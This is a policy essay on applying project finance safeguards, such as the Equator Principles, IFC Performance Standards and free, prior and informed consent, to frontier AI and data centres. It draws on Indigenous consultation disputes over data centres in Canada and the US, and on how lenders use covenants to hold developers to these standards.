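# Consent and Affected-Community Standards from Project Finance Applied to Frontier AI Deployment

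## Safeguards in project finance and the argument for extending them to AI

Project finance funds large installations such as dams, mines, pipelines and power plants. The lender expects to be repaid from the project's earnings and usually has little claim on the rest of the sponsoring company's business. Development banks have attached environmental and social conditions, called safeguards, to loans for such projects since about 1980, and many commercial banks have done so since 2003. Safeguards require the borrower to identify the people the project will harm, consult them and sometimes obtain their consent, restore what they lose, and answer their complaints.

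Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build and release these models make decisions that affect many people who had no part in making them. Perhaps the companies owe those people something like what a dam builder owes the people of the valley. The similarity alone does not establish this, and much depends on what the project finance safeguards require and why lenders adopted them.

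### Why lenders took on duties to outsiders

The glossary of the Equator Principles (2020), a voluntary framework for banks, defines project finance as lending in which the lender looks mainly to the project's revenue for repayment and as security. The borrower is usually a special purpose vehicle, a company that may do nothing except develop, own and operate the installation. If a power plant sells no electricity, the lender has little to fall back on besides the plant. A blockade of the access road or a court order halting construction is therefore a risk to the bank as well as the builder, which gives the bank one reason to care about people who are not party to the loan.

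A development bank's mission gives it another reason to adopt safeguards. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, exists to fight poverty, and a loan that leaves a community poorer defeats that purpose. Its Sustainability Policy (IFC, 2012) states an intent to "do no harm" and a commitment that the costs of development should not fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people.

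Commercial banks had no such mission, and they moved under pressure. In April 2003 the Rainforest Action Network suspended a three-year campaign against Citigroup after the bank promised stricter lending policies. Lobe's *Citigroup Yields to Pressure from Environmentalists* (2003) reported that a week earlier the group had begun running advertisements that urged Citigroup's customers to destroy their credit cards. Pipelines and dams had become a reputational risk for the banks that financed them, according to GlobalCapital's *A matter of principle*. Ten banks launched the Equator Principles that June, after four of them (ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB) had led the work. IJGlobal's *A matter of principal* explains that they borrowed IFC's rules because writing their own would have taken years and they wanted a neutral standard that no one bank could claim.

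The borrower owes these duties to the bank, and the people affected by the project are not parties to the contract. They benefit if the bank chooses to enforce it. The Equator Principles include a disclaimer that they "do not create any rights in, or liability to, any person".

### From the World Bank to the Equator Principles

The first of these rules was the World Bank's 1980 policy on involuntary resettlement. Ferris (2014) traces the Bank's later policies on the environment and on Indigenous peoples back to it. In 1993 the Bank created the Inspection Panel, which takes complaints from people who believe the Bank has broken its own rules. The Bank grouped ten policies under the name "Safeguard Policies" in 1998, according to the Bank Information Center (2026), a group that monitors development banks. *Safeguard policies and performance standards* (Bretton Woods Project, 2009) dates IFC's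 adoption of these safeguards to 1999. In 2006 IFC replaced them with eight Performance Standards, which set out what the client company must do. The commercial banks had based the Equator Principles on IFC's older rules, but they switched to the Performance Standards the same year and revised the Principles again in 2013 and 2020. The World Bank replaced its own safeguards with an Environmental and Social Framework in 2016, so the Bank and IFC, both part of the World Bank Group, now use different texts.

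The current Performance Standards date from 2012. Performance Standard 1 (PS1) covers assessment and management, and applies to every project with environmental or social risks (IFC, 2012). The other seven cover labour, pollution, community health and safety, land acquisition and resettlement, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. IFC is revising the whole framework and expects to open a public consultation in January 2027.

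These rules apply widely, though fewer banks follow them than before. *Environmental governance in international banking* (Wright, 2008) put the share of the project finance market under the Equator Principles at over 85 percent. The number of signatories has since fallen from 138 to 126, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), with many American banks leaving in 2024. The principles cover project finance for projects that cost $10 million or more, and certain larger corporate loans in which most of the money goes to one project, but not loans for a company's general purposes. In 35 rich "Designated Countries", including the United States, the Equator Principles banks presume that national institutions protect people well enough, and mainly check whether the project complies with local law. Elsewhere the project must meet the Performance Standards.

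### One dam, from loan application to complaint

Suppose a company wants to dam a river in a middle-income country. The dam would cost $600 million and flood a valley where 4,000 people live. Some of them belong to an Indigenous people that has fished the upper river for generations under customary rights. IFC and three Equator banks are considering a loan.

The lenders first sort the project by risk. Category A is for projects with potentially significant harms that are "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B is for projects whose potential harms are limited, few, largely reversible and easy to mitigate, and Category C is for projects with little or no harm. Flooding a valley is hard to reverse, so the dam goes into Category A and the full sequence of safeguards applies.

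The company then carries out an environmental and social impact assessment. Under PS1 it must look beyond the construction site to what IFC calls the area of influence, which includes the combined effect of the dam and any other dams planned on the river. It also includes associated facilities, such as a transmission line that the dam needs to be viable and that the state utility would not otherwise build. The company must identify people whom the project would harm more because they are poor, old, disabled or otherwise vulnerable. It must first try to avoid each harm, then reduce it, then compensate for it, but only "wherever technically and financially feasible", and one test of financial feasibility is whether the extra cost could make the project unviable. An independent consultant reviews the assessment for the banks.

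The valley's say in the project depends on how badly the dam will hurt it and on who lives there. The Performance Standards define affected communities as local communities directly affected by the project. The company must consult any that face adverse impacts, which means letting them give their views and responding to them. Because this dam threatens significant harm, the company must also carry out what IFC calls informed consultation and participation. It must hold repeated exchanges with the communities, build their views into its decisions on matters such as mitigation and the sharing of benefits, and tell them how it did so. It does not have to reach agreement with them. IFC separately checks for "broad community support", which it may find even where some groups object. Only the Indigenous fishing people, a minority of the 4,000, come under the stronger rule of free, prior and informed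 consent (FPIC), which requires their agreement, given through their own institutions, before the decision.

The assessment and the talks produce a list of measures, such as building replacement houses before the water rises and maintaining a minimum flow in the river below the dam. Where the company's plans fall short of the standards, the company and the lenders agree on an action plan to close the gaps. These commitments go into the loan agreement as covenants, or promises to the lender, which gives the safeguards some force. The company reports at least once a year, and an independent expert checks the reports. If the houses are late, the lenders work with the company to fix the problem within an agreed period. If that fails, the lenders may declare a default, but they are not required to, and the covenants last only as long as the loan.

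The company must run a grievance mechanism that costs nothing to use, protects people from retaliation, and doesn't prevent them from going to court. If the mechanism fails the villagers, they can turn to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), an office independent of IFC's management. They have this option because IFC is one of the lenders. If the Equator banks were the only lenders, the villagers would have no equivalent central office to turn to.

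Real projects often depart from this sequence. In 2020 BankTrack, which campaigns against many of the projects concerned, looked at 37 Equator projects in high-risk sectors. For 24, it could not find evidence of both a consultation process and a grievance mechanism, including 16 for which it found evidence of neither. Some of these projects may have had processes that BankTrack could not find. But according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page, the network's office does not verify what the banks report, so outsiders have little evidence to check BankTrack's count against. IFC's loans appear to have a similar problem. *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?*, by the monitoring group Bank Information Center, describes significant gaps between policy and implementation.

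### What deploying frontier AI involves

A developer builds a model, and a deployer puts it to use on or among people. One company may do both. These terms cover several activities that affect different people, but the activities are often conflated in arguments about AI and consent.

Building a data centre is the activity most like building a dam. A data centre has a site and neighbours, and it uses water and electricity. The Equator Principles network published guidance for such projects in June 2026 (Equator Principles, 2026). Training a model means running a long computation to fit it to very large amounts of data. This affects the people who wrote or labelled the data, who may live far from the machines. Release makes the trained model available to everyone or to a few chosen customers. Deployment follows when, for example, an employer uses the model to screen applicants or a hospital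 uses it to answer patients. Applicants whom the model screens out may never learn that it was involved.

These activities can be separate in practice. A single data centre can serve many models, and a developer can train a model and never release it. A town's agreement to host a data centre therefore does little to establish consent to the models it runs. The town can speak for itself about water and noise, but it has no standing to accept risks on behalf of a translator on another continent.

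### The argument and its weak points

The case for carrying safeguards over to AI runs as follows.

1. Large projects impose serious costs on people who did not choose them and who have little redress.
2. Whoever imposes such costs has duties to assess them, to consult the people who bear them or obtain their consent, to hear complaints and to restore losses.
3. Deploying frontier AI imposes costs of the same kind.
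4. It is possible to carry out these duties for AI.
5. So those who deploy frontier AI owe similar duties to the people it affects.

Few people in development finance would dispute premise 1. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) describes communities in the Philippines and Cambodia that are often harmed by projects backed by the World Bank Group and struggle to obtain any remedy. One can accept the premise and still think that many of those projects were worth building.

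Premise 2, the step from burdens to duties, is more open to doubt, because the history supports two readings of it. On a prudential reading, banks look after villagers because angry villagers endanger loans and reputations. If that were the whole basis, the duties would carry over to AI only where harm to outsiders threatens somebody's returns. On a moral reading, which the argument needs, imposing a serious burden on people who did not choose it creates a duty to them, whoever is lending. Lenders lean towards the moral reading, at least on paper. IFC recognises that businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights whatever governments do, and the Equator banks commit to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for and address the harm they do to people.

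A critic could say that protecting outsiders is a job for legislation and the courts. The Equator Principles partly reflect this view, since they use local law as the main test in a list of Designated Countries. Relying on local law seems less safe for AI. Even if American law works well for dams, it does not follow that it protects people from a new technology, or that it protects people who live elsewhere.

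Premise 3 is that the harms are of the same kind. This should be taken to mean that, although their physical causes differ, the harms are serious and the people who bear them did not choose them and have little redress. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, has made a roughly similar case. Its *AI backlash is brewing*, published in April 2026, argues that protests against data centres and unease about frontier models are symptoms of one failure of governance. Residents near data centres report that companies consult them and then change nothing. A handful of companies, and a small number of people within them, control frontier systems that could reshape cybersecurity and whole economies. The institute wants a say for everyone whose life AI materially affects, including data workers, users, the wider public and the neighbours of data centres.

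IHRB's best support for premise 3 is its comparison with the trade liberalisation of the 1990s, when national gains obscured heavy losses in particular places. The support is uneven. Residents can observe the harms the article attributes to data centres, which are higher utility bills, water stress and environmental damage, but the harms it lists for models, which are bias, loss of agency and concentrated power, are risks to large populations more than recorded injuries to particular people. The article also supports premise 2 because it relies on the same UN Guiding Principles that the Equator banks accept, although it does not draw on lenders' safeguards.

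IHRB offers less on premise 4, whether anyone could carry out the duties. For data centres, it suggests community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts between a company and local people, but warns that these work only where the community has capacity and bargaining power. For frontier models, it suggests shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before deployment, and independent audits. These measures give roles to regulators and auditors, but none by itself gives affected people a vote or a way to file complaints. IHRB also observes that many of the most significant AI risks are hard to quantify and escape existing accountability mechanisms, which, if anything, counts against premise 4.

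The argument depends mostly on that premise, which breaks into five conditions. All five hold for the dam, at least in principle. The lenders have leverage because the company needs their money and has to accept their terms. The affected people can be identified, since a surveyor can draw the line the water will reach and list the households below it. They also have some form of representation, because the fishing people have institutions that can agree or refuse on their behalf, and the other villagers can choose spokespeople. Someone can hear a complaint and trace the damage to the dam. Restoration is at least conceivable, because the company can provide land, houses and money, though companies have sometimes done this badly.

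Each of these conditions is uncertain for a released model. The developer may not depend on any lender that cares about outsiders. The people the model affects may be scattered across many countries and have nothing else in common, with no list of who they are and no council to represent them. A person harmed by an automated decision may not know whether to blame the developer, the deployer or neither. It is also unclear how to restore someone's career when there is no longer demand for their work.

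Some duties depend on these conditions more than others. Consent requires that the affected people be identified and represented. A complaints office can begin work without either condition, because people with grievances come forward themselves. Assessment needs only a rough idea of who is at risk and someone able to insist that the assessment be done. So if one condition is missing, the argument could fail for some duties and still succeed for others.

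It is also somewhat unclear what follows when a condition fails outright. A dam builder who could not discover which villages lay downstream would hardly be free to start building, which counts against the view that a duty lapses when nobody can fulfill it. IFC faces a similar problem when a project's outcome depends on third parties, such as government agencies, that its client does not control. It considers whether the risk is manageable and on what conditions, and accepts that some risks may require it to withhold support. By the same reasoning, a developer's inability to consult the people it may harm could be a reason to delay or narrow a release.

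## AI data centres, where the standards already apply

A data centre often has its own loan, so banks can apply project finance safeguards to it directly. In May 2026 the network behind the Equator Principles (2026) released guidance on how to do this, written by the engineering consultancy Arup. Arup explained how the existing requirements apply to an industry in which many borrowers may be new to them, and added no further requirements. A company that pays for a data centre out of its general borrowing can still avoid the Principles.

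### What makes a data centre high-risk

Arup advises banks to assume that a data centre could do significant harm until the borrower supplies information that shows otherwise. The Equator Principles guidance lists features that point towards Category A, the highest risk category. Some concern the site, such as undeveloped land, sensitive surroundings, or a land purchase that may take away people's homes or livelihoods. Others include water-intensive cooling in a region where water is scarce, a grid with high carbon emissions, and a new fossil-fuel plant that will run continuously. The list also covers labour abuses in the supply chain and a construction workforce large enough to need its own housing. No single feature determines the category. Arup's example of a Category B project is an 80-megawatt centre on an old warehouse site, and its Category C example is a refit of one company's server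 room.

The power plants, transmission lines and waterworks that supply a data centre can have larger effects than the building itself. The safeguards cover these as associated facilities, as they did the dam's transmission line. An associated facility is one that the project does not fund but needs to be viable, and that nobody would build or expand without the project. Grids are expanding more slowly than developers can build data centres, so developers increasingly turn to gas plants beside the site. If the borrower controls the plant, the banks may treat it as part of the project. If a utility owns it, it may be an associated facility, and the banks still look at its pollution but also consider how much influence the borrower has over the utility. Water mains, sewers and treatment works can qualify even when a town owns them, and so can fibre routes and the stations where undersea cables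 come ashore. Without this rule, a developer could keep the most polluting parts of a project out of the banks' review by leaving them to a utility.

Leasing creates what Arup calls the "operational control" challenge. In a common arrangement called core and shell, a developer borrows the money, constructs the building and leases it to a technology company. The tenant installs the computers and decides how hard to run them, which largely determines how much electricity the centre uses. The Equator Principles guidance divides control and responsibility between developer and tenant roughly as follows.

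| Kind of harm | Who can influence it | Who is legally responsible | Whose reputation is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction: noise, dust, traffic, waste | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Operation: energy, emissions, water, electronic waste | Tenant | Tenant for the systems it runs; developer or owner for site permits | Developer and tenant |
| Lasting or cumulative: water stress, community opposition | Both, but the developer has little influence after leasing | Developer or owner, where it holds the permits | Developer |

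A neighbour whose well runs low would fall in the last row, because the tenant's demand drives the problem but the developer made the promises to the bank. Arup proposes that the developer write performance targets, reporting duties and audit rights into the lease, but concedes that developers may treat the tenant's effects as somebody else's concern. Carbon accounting makes this attitude easier to maintain. Electricity can account for up to 80 percent of a data centre's lifetime emissions, but when the tenant controls its use, those emissions can fall into a class that the Principles don't require the borrower to count. The arrangement can also help neighbours, because large technology companies that commission a building to their own specification often impose strict environmental terms on the developer to protect their reputations.

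A bank's influence shrinks as a project advances. During concept and design, the bank can still press for another site or cooling method. During construction, it may get small design changes and better monitoring. Once the centre is operating, it mostly reads reports and suggests improvements.

### What the neighbours of a one-gigawatt campus would be owed

The Equator Principles guidance includes a hypothetical Category A project in a Designated Country, where the banks would normally rely on local law. A developer is constructing ten buildings, with about one gigawatt of computing capacity, on at least 30 hectares of undeveloped land. The region is semi-arid and short of water, and small communities border the site. The evaporative cooling system saves electricity but uses a great deal of water. A local utility will supply power from gas plants until the third year of operation, when a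 dedicated renewable energy farm should take over. The project also needs a new substation and about ten kilometres of power line. A technology company will lease the campus. Construction has begun, but nobody has consulted the neighbours, and nobody has carried out a full environmental and social impact assessment because national law does not require one.

Arup concludes that local law is not enough here and that the banks must also assess the project against the Performance Standards. This weakens the usual presumption that local law is enough in Designated Countries. A country is designated if it belongs to the OECD and appears on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. The Equator Principles banks do not assess for themselves how well its laws protect people. National income is a rough guide to whether a country regulates dams competently, and probably a worse guide for an industry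 growing faster than regulators can adapt.

The banks' involvement would entitle the neighbours in the example to the same assessment, consultation, complaints process and yearly reporting to the lenders as the people in the dam's valley. Under the Equator Principles, the missing assessment should cover effects on human rights, and the borrower must put at least a summary online and provide the documents in the local language. Arup wants the complaints process to deal specifically with water. The banks would check whether the borrower has a plan to limit the strain on local water supplies and whether it could secure its own water. A separate plan would coordinate the companies responsible for the gas plants, the substation and the energy farm.

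Much of this would come late, because the Principles say the borrower should disclose risks to the neighbours before construction starts, and in the example construction has already started. The developer has already chosen the site and the cooling system, which largely determine how much water the campus will take. The neighbours could still win monitoring, limits or an alternative supply, but a bank could more easily have asked for a different design earlier.

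Arup's example also omits PS5, the standard on land acquisition and resettlement, although it lists physical and economic displacement among the possible effects of the campus, the energy farm and the power line. It names only PS1 on assessment, PS3 on pollution and resource use, and PS4 on community health and safety as applicable. A herder who lost grazing land to the energy farm could complain, but none of these three is the standard lenders use to restore livelihoods. The omission may be an oversight in a short illustration, and a bank could add PS5 once the assessment confirmed that people would lose land.

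None of the neighbours could veto the campus. As with the dam, only an Indigenous people whose customary land the campus affected would be owed a process aimed at free, prior and informed consent.

### Where the guidance stops

In two paragraphs on data use, Arup recognises risks to privacy and freedom of expression, for example where a state can intercept communications or order a network shutdown, and observes that operators "typically do not control the downstream use of digital services". The Equator Principles guidance asks banks to consider who the borrower's clients are and what they intend to do, but leaves the final judgement on data use and the centre's purpose to each bank, under its own list of excluded or sensitive industries. Two banks could therefore both follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions on a loan for the same campus, for example one whose tenant sells surveillance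 software.

The standards therefore cover the data centre and its power and water supplies, but they set no common rule for what the models running there do. A community could receive everything the Principles offer without learning whether those models will screen job applicants or write malware.

Lack of control does not fully explain this limit. A core-and-shell developer does not control its tenant's electricity use either, yet Arup recommends addressing that use through conditions in the lease. A lease could in principle also require the tenant to assess the harm its models may do and publish the results. A better reason for caution is that such a clause would be fairly easy to write but much harder to make effective. A bank's environmental consultants know how to measure a falling water table, but few of them could judge a frontier model. One campus may also run models for thousands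 of customers and change them every few weeks, and a tenant that disliked the conditions could move the work to another campus.

### Wonder Valley and the Bell site

O'Leary Digital, a company backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary, wants to build a data centre campus called Wonder Valley south of Grande Prairie in Alberta, Canada, at a cost of about $70 billion. The campus's planned capacity is 7.5 gigawatts according to *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) and nine according to *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026). By either figure, it is several times larger than Arup's example. The site lies within the territory of Treaty 8, an agreement between First Nations and the Crown. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which has about 4,000 members, says its rights and traplines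 extend well beyond its reserve and throughout that territory.

The dispute began over a licence Alberta gave the local government, the Municipal District of Greenview, to take six million cubic metres of water from the Smoky River to cool the data centre. The completed campus would need 24 million. Appel (2026), in *O’Leary data centre faces setback in court*, reports that Alberta did not consult the Nation before granting the licence. The Nation challenged the licence in court in 2025. O'Leary Digital tried to have the case thrown out because the Nation had not named the company as a party, but a court refused in August 2026. The company has appealed, according to Walker (2026), in *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front*. The hearing on the licence itself was due in December 2026.

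Weisberg describes two more challenges that the Nation brought that autumn. One contests Alberta's decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment. The other concerns the province's consultation, which the Nation says was at the lowest possible level and gave it 15 working days to respond to the project plans. Chief Sheldon Sunshine fears that the campus will worsen drought and heat the surrounding area, and says that going to court appears to be the only way to get answers. The province maintains that data centres do not need impact assessments. These claims are in litigation, and the courts may not accept them.

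Canada is a Designated Country, so Wonder Valley tests the presumption that local law is good enough. If the developer sought project finance from Equator banks, the banks would almost certainly place the campus in Category A and require the assessment that Alberta waived. The waterworks might count as an associated facility even though the district holds the licence. If the project affected land under customary use, the banks would also need an independent consultant to compare the consultation with PS7, the standard on Indigenous peoples. Fifteen working days would be hard to defend, because *Evaluating Projects with Affected Indigenous Peoples* (Equator Principles, 2020) advises that communities need enough time to build consensus, which may take longer than a company's own decisions.

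The banks could still lend over the Nation's objection. Under the same Equator Principles advice, the consent process may apply to only one part of a project, such as a water intake, when only that part affects Indigenous land. A bank may also finance a project after good-faith negotiations end without agreement. So the safeguards would have given Sturgeon Lake an impact assessment and a longer hearing, but would not have guaranteed it the final decision.

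A second Canadian site raises the question of which nations a developer should ask. In March 2026 Bell Canada and the government of Saskatchewan announced a 300-megawatt data centre near Regina. *New AI Data Centre sparks concerns* (Raine, 2026) reports that it is being built beside land that George Gordon First Nation has acquired, and that a member of that Nation has raised concerns about it. Locals complain of a lack of consultation. In October, with construction already under way, another nation, Carry the Kettle, asked both levels of government and Bell to pause the work until a proper environmental assessment had been done and the Nation had been "consulted and accommodated in accordance with the Treaty". *Carry the Kettle First Nation call on provincial and federal governments* (paNOW, 2026) puts the Nation's main reserve about 90 kilometres from the site and gives the centre's size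 as 1.2 gigawatts.

Carry the Kettle bases its claim on a treaty. A bank could decide that people 90 kilometres away are not an affected community under the Performance Standards unless the centre draws on their water or crosses land they use. A developer could therefore consult everyone covered by the lenders' definition and still fail to consult people to whom the state has legal obligations.

Complaints that developers consult too late, or not at all, are common in western Canada. In July 2026, Siksika Nation objected that nobody had formally engaged it on a data centre in its traditional territory, despite promises to do so (Watson, 2026, *Siksika Nation expresses concerns over lack of consultation regarding potential data centre*). An energy company has apologised to Bigstone Cree Nation over its proposal for a gas plant and data centre near Wabasca, Alberta (Khanna, 2026, *Energy firm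 apologizes to Bigstone Cree Nation*). These accounts come mostly from people with a grievance, and consultations that go smoothly get less press coverage.

### Nations that refuse and nations that build

Indigenous governments take different positions on data centres. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), a survey of tribes in the United States, found that some reject the largest data centres, some embrace them, and others have paused development while they study the effects. Ironcloud (2026) reports in *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* that the Northern Cheyenne council in Montana voted to ban data centres, while the neighbouring Apsáalooke had taken no position by October.

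The Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma went furthest in consulting its own citizens. Its principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr., ordered a study in February 2026, which a task force carried out. The task force surveyed nearly 1,600 citizens, of whom 64 percent opposed data centres, 14 percent favoured them and the rest were unsure, according to KGOU's *Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data centers on tribally owned, trust lands* (2026). Its 37-page report (Cherokee Nation, 2026) also covers how much the Nation and its businesses use data centres and AI. In August Hoskin banned hyperscale data centres, the very large kind, on land that the Nation owns or that the federal government holds in trust.

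The ban has a limited reach because other people own much of the land inside the reservation. KGOU reports that two projects are already under development there, near Owasso and in Claremore. According to Anadisgoi, the Nation's news outlet, Hoskin has said that the Nation will not support a project on such sites without proper consultation, and that companies should approach the Nation early. A company that owns its site may be able to proceed without that support.

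The survey question was about policy in general, and a survey is weaker than a vote, but this is the closest thing to a published consent process that has come to light. No developer appears to have published a consent document for a particular data centre that states who will decide, what information they will receive, and what will happen if they refuse.

Some Indigenous nations take part in data-centre projects as owners or business partners. Data Holdings runs a tribally owned data centre, and Colusa Indian Energy develops power projects and has partnered with data centres. The US Department of Energy invited both to describe their experience to other tribes in a webinar. In Canada's Northwest Territories, a local firm has proposed a data centre on Kátł'odeeche First Nation land and insists that it does not plan a hyperscale AI facility (Blake, 2026, *What should the NWT's approach to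 data centres look like?*).

When a tribe owns the data centre, there is no outside developer to seek its consent. The tribe's government decides whether to build, what to charge and when to stop, which is more control than any safeguard provides. But a government's decision to build does not show that its members agree, and there is less public information about how these tribes consulted their members than about the disputes. There is disagreement within nations, and *The Data Center Debate Taking Over Native American Tribes* (Ironcloud, 2026) found Native candidates for office far from unified on AI infrastructure.

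Most of the objections concern water, land, heat and treaty rights, which an impact assessment could cover, but some are to generative AI itself. Honor the Earth's *30 Tribal Nations Convene in Historic Summit on Data Center Resistance* describes how the Indigenous-led environmental group gathered organisers and leaders from 30 nations in Tulsa to plan resistance to both hyperscale data centres and generative AI. The Equator Principles offer no obvious place for objections to the technology, so a community that opposes what the models do would have to object on other grounds, such as water use.

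### Community benefit agreements

Neighbours can also negotiate their own contract with the developer, called a community benefit agreement. The developer promises things such as jobs, payments, noise limits or a cap on water use, and local groups usually promise to support the project or at least not to fight it. Unlike the loan agreement, this contract includes the neighbours as parties, so they can sue if the developer breaks it.

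How much compensation neighbours can get for a data centre depends on their power to block or delay it. Suppose a developer has two possible sites, and the second would cost $30 million more. The first is in a town that expects $10 million worth of harm and controls the building permit. The developer would pay up to $30 million to avoid moving, and the town should want at least $10 million, so a payment between those amounts could suit both. If the province issues the permit instead, the town's refusal costs the developer nothing, and the developer may offer very little, although the harm is still $10 million. A lawsuit could restore some of the town's bargaining power. If it had a one in four chance of causing a delay that would cost the developer $40 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $10 million to settle.

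A nation that owns the land has strong bargaining power because it can refuse a lease. Sturgeon Lake does not own the Wonder Valley site, and its bargaining power comes mainly from the chance that a court will side with it. Residents with no permit to withhold and no money for lawyers have less bargaining power. Developers can also make communities compete with each other where several want the jobs.

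The US Department of Energy (2026) has published a questionnaire for tribes to use before or during their first conversations with a developer. Its questions include how the developer will share decisions with the tribe and why it is pursuing tribal land. The tribe could use an honest answer to the second question to judge how good the developer's alternatives are, and so how much to ask for. In a separate fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) lists what a tribe might gain, including rent, sales of power, new infrastructure and jobs, and advises tribes to weigh these against water use and local effects.

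Timing affects the neighbours' leverage much as it affects the banks'. Before construction, the developer can still move or redesign the project, and neighbours can influence the developer by threatening to oppose it. Afterwards, they have little left to bargain with unless the developer needs their agreement to expand.

The protection a community gets from a benefit agreement therefore depends on its bargaining power, whereas under safeguards lenders are supposed to ask more of a borrower when a project will do more harm. A badly affected community that has nothing to withhold, such as a permit, may get a poor agreement or none. Better legal advice would help it use the power it has, but could not give it control over a permit. A developer can also sign with the host town alone and leave out the people downstream, whom the Equator Principles would require it to identify and consult.

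## Lenders' leverage and who could hold it over an AI developer

A dam builder accepts safeguards because it needs the bank's money. To impose similar safeguards on an AI developer, someone must be able and willing to withhold something the developer needs. Banks have the most experience with this kind of leverage, which they exercise mainly through loan agreements.

### How a loan agreement binds the borrower

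The Equator Principles are rules for banks, so a borrower's promise to comply with them is usually not enough. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ensuring That Loan Documents Address Equator Principles and Trade Sanctions* advises lawyers to convert the principles into specific clauses of the loan. The Equator Principles Association's *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014) offers sample clauses.

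Some clauses set conditions that the borrower must meet before it receives money. Before the first payment, it must submit its permits, its impact assessment and a report in which an independent consultant confirms that the plan for managing harm during construction is working. On sensitive projects, the bank can require an update before every later payment, including a list of the promised actions the borrower has completed. In other clauses, called covenants, the borrower promises to follow the plan and report on it, let the lenders inspect its books, respond to protests and not make major changes to the plan without permission.

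A broken covenant can be an event of default, and so can a lawsuit over environmental or social harm if it is serious enough to threaten the project. A default entitles the lenders to cancel the rest of the loan, demand immediate repayment of what they have lent, and seize the collateral.

A bank's influence shrinks as a project advances, partly because the bank pays out the loan in instalments. Suppose the lenders to the dam agree to lend $400 million in eight equal instalments. If the company is behind on the replacement houses when the second instalment is due, the lenders can hold back $350 million, and the company cannot finish the dam without it. When the last instalment is due, they can hold back only $50 million. After that, they can only threaten to call a default, and the company may doubt that they would. If the company owes $400 million and a forced sale of the dam would raise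 $300 million, calling a default over late houses could cost the lenders $100 million.

The covenants end when the borrower repays the loan. If the borrower refinances or sells the project during construction, the new bank must take reasonable steps to carry over any existing obligations, but it need not create them if there are none, according to the Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (2020). Once the project is complete, the Principles do not cover refinancing. A company could therefore build a data centre with a loan from Equator banks, replace the loan when the centre opens, and be free of the covenants just as the centre begins to draw most of its water and electricity.

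### What the Equator Principles cover

The Equator Principles apply to five financial products.

| Product | When the Principles apply |
|---|---|
| Advice on project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Project-related corporate loan | Most of the loan relates to one project that the borrower controls; the whole loan and the bank's own share are each at least $50 million; the loan lasts at least two years |
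| Bridge loan (a temporary loan) | It lasts less than two years, and the borrower intends to replace it with project finance or a corporate loan that would qualify |
| Refinancing or purchase of a project | The original loan followed the Principles, the project has not changed materially, and it is not yet complete |

The duties are lighter for advice and bridge loans, where the bank mainly asks the client to confirm that it will follow the Principles when it seeks long-term finance.

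Much of corporate finance falls outside this list. The Principles exclude loans for general corporate purposes and most loans secured on equipment, such as aircraft. They also exclude project bonds, even when the underwriting bank also lends to the project. Shares and a company's own cash are not on the list either. A loan can also fall outside the Principles if it funds several projects at once. In one of the Equator Principles Association's examples, a corporation borrows $1.8 billion for three unrelated factories that cost $600 million each. No factory receives more than half of the loan, so the Principles apply to none of them. The same reasoning would exempt a similar loan for three separate data centres.

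### How AI companies raise money

In November 2026 Reuters reported a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts the figure at more than $305 billion, over twice the previous year's total and around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Wider definitions of AI-related debt give larger figures, such as the $599 billion in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Buyers of a company's general bonds lend to the whole company and have no say over a particular site, and the Equator Principles do not apply to such bonds.

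AI companies also use structures that look much more like project finance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar reports that this opacity comes partly from special purpose vehicles, which the cloud companies support with leases and guarantees.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is an example. In October 2025 Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to develop the campus, at a cost of about $27 billion. The funds own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns the rest and leases the buildings. Like the dam, Hyperion has its own company, its own site and its own income. But the money came largely from bonds, which the venture's backers sold privately to Pimco and other investors, so the Equator Principles did not apply to that borrowing. If Equator banks had made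 a project finance loan for the campus, they would have had to assess it and might well have placed it in Category A.

Even where banks lend to data centres, many of the likely lenders are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were among the American banks that left in 2024. The remaining signatories could not agree to refuse AI projects, because the Principles rule out any "collective boycott of any Client, Sector or Project" in order to comply with competition law. One bank's refusal has little effect on a borrower when other banks want the business.

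Lenders have even less leverage over the companies that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of their capital by selling shares, and the Principles contain no conditions for shareholders to impose. An investor with a large stake could still make its funding conditional on an impact assessment before each major release. But this would be a new practice, and the investor would be asking the company to delay the product expected to earn its return.

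Investors may gain leverage as AI companies need more outside money. The Bank of England expects those needs to grow again in 2027, and the financing to spread further into private credit and riskier corporate lending. Private lenders often negotiate detailed covenants, so they could add social ones. So far, they have less reason to do so than the Equator banks had in 2003, when campaigners were targeting the banks' retail customers.

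### Whether lenders' standards change what gets built

Even perfect loan covenants could make no difference if harmful projects find money elsewhere. *Project financing in vanishing forests* (Cojoianu, Faour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It matched 3,793 projects in 115 countries with the loans that financed them between 1990 and 2024, which gave 9,037 project-loan pairs. It measured each project's distance from the nearest protected natural area and the forest loss around it, and checked whether the banks arranging the loan had policies on nature. It then compared interest margins, meaning what the borrower pays above a benchmark rate.

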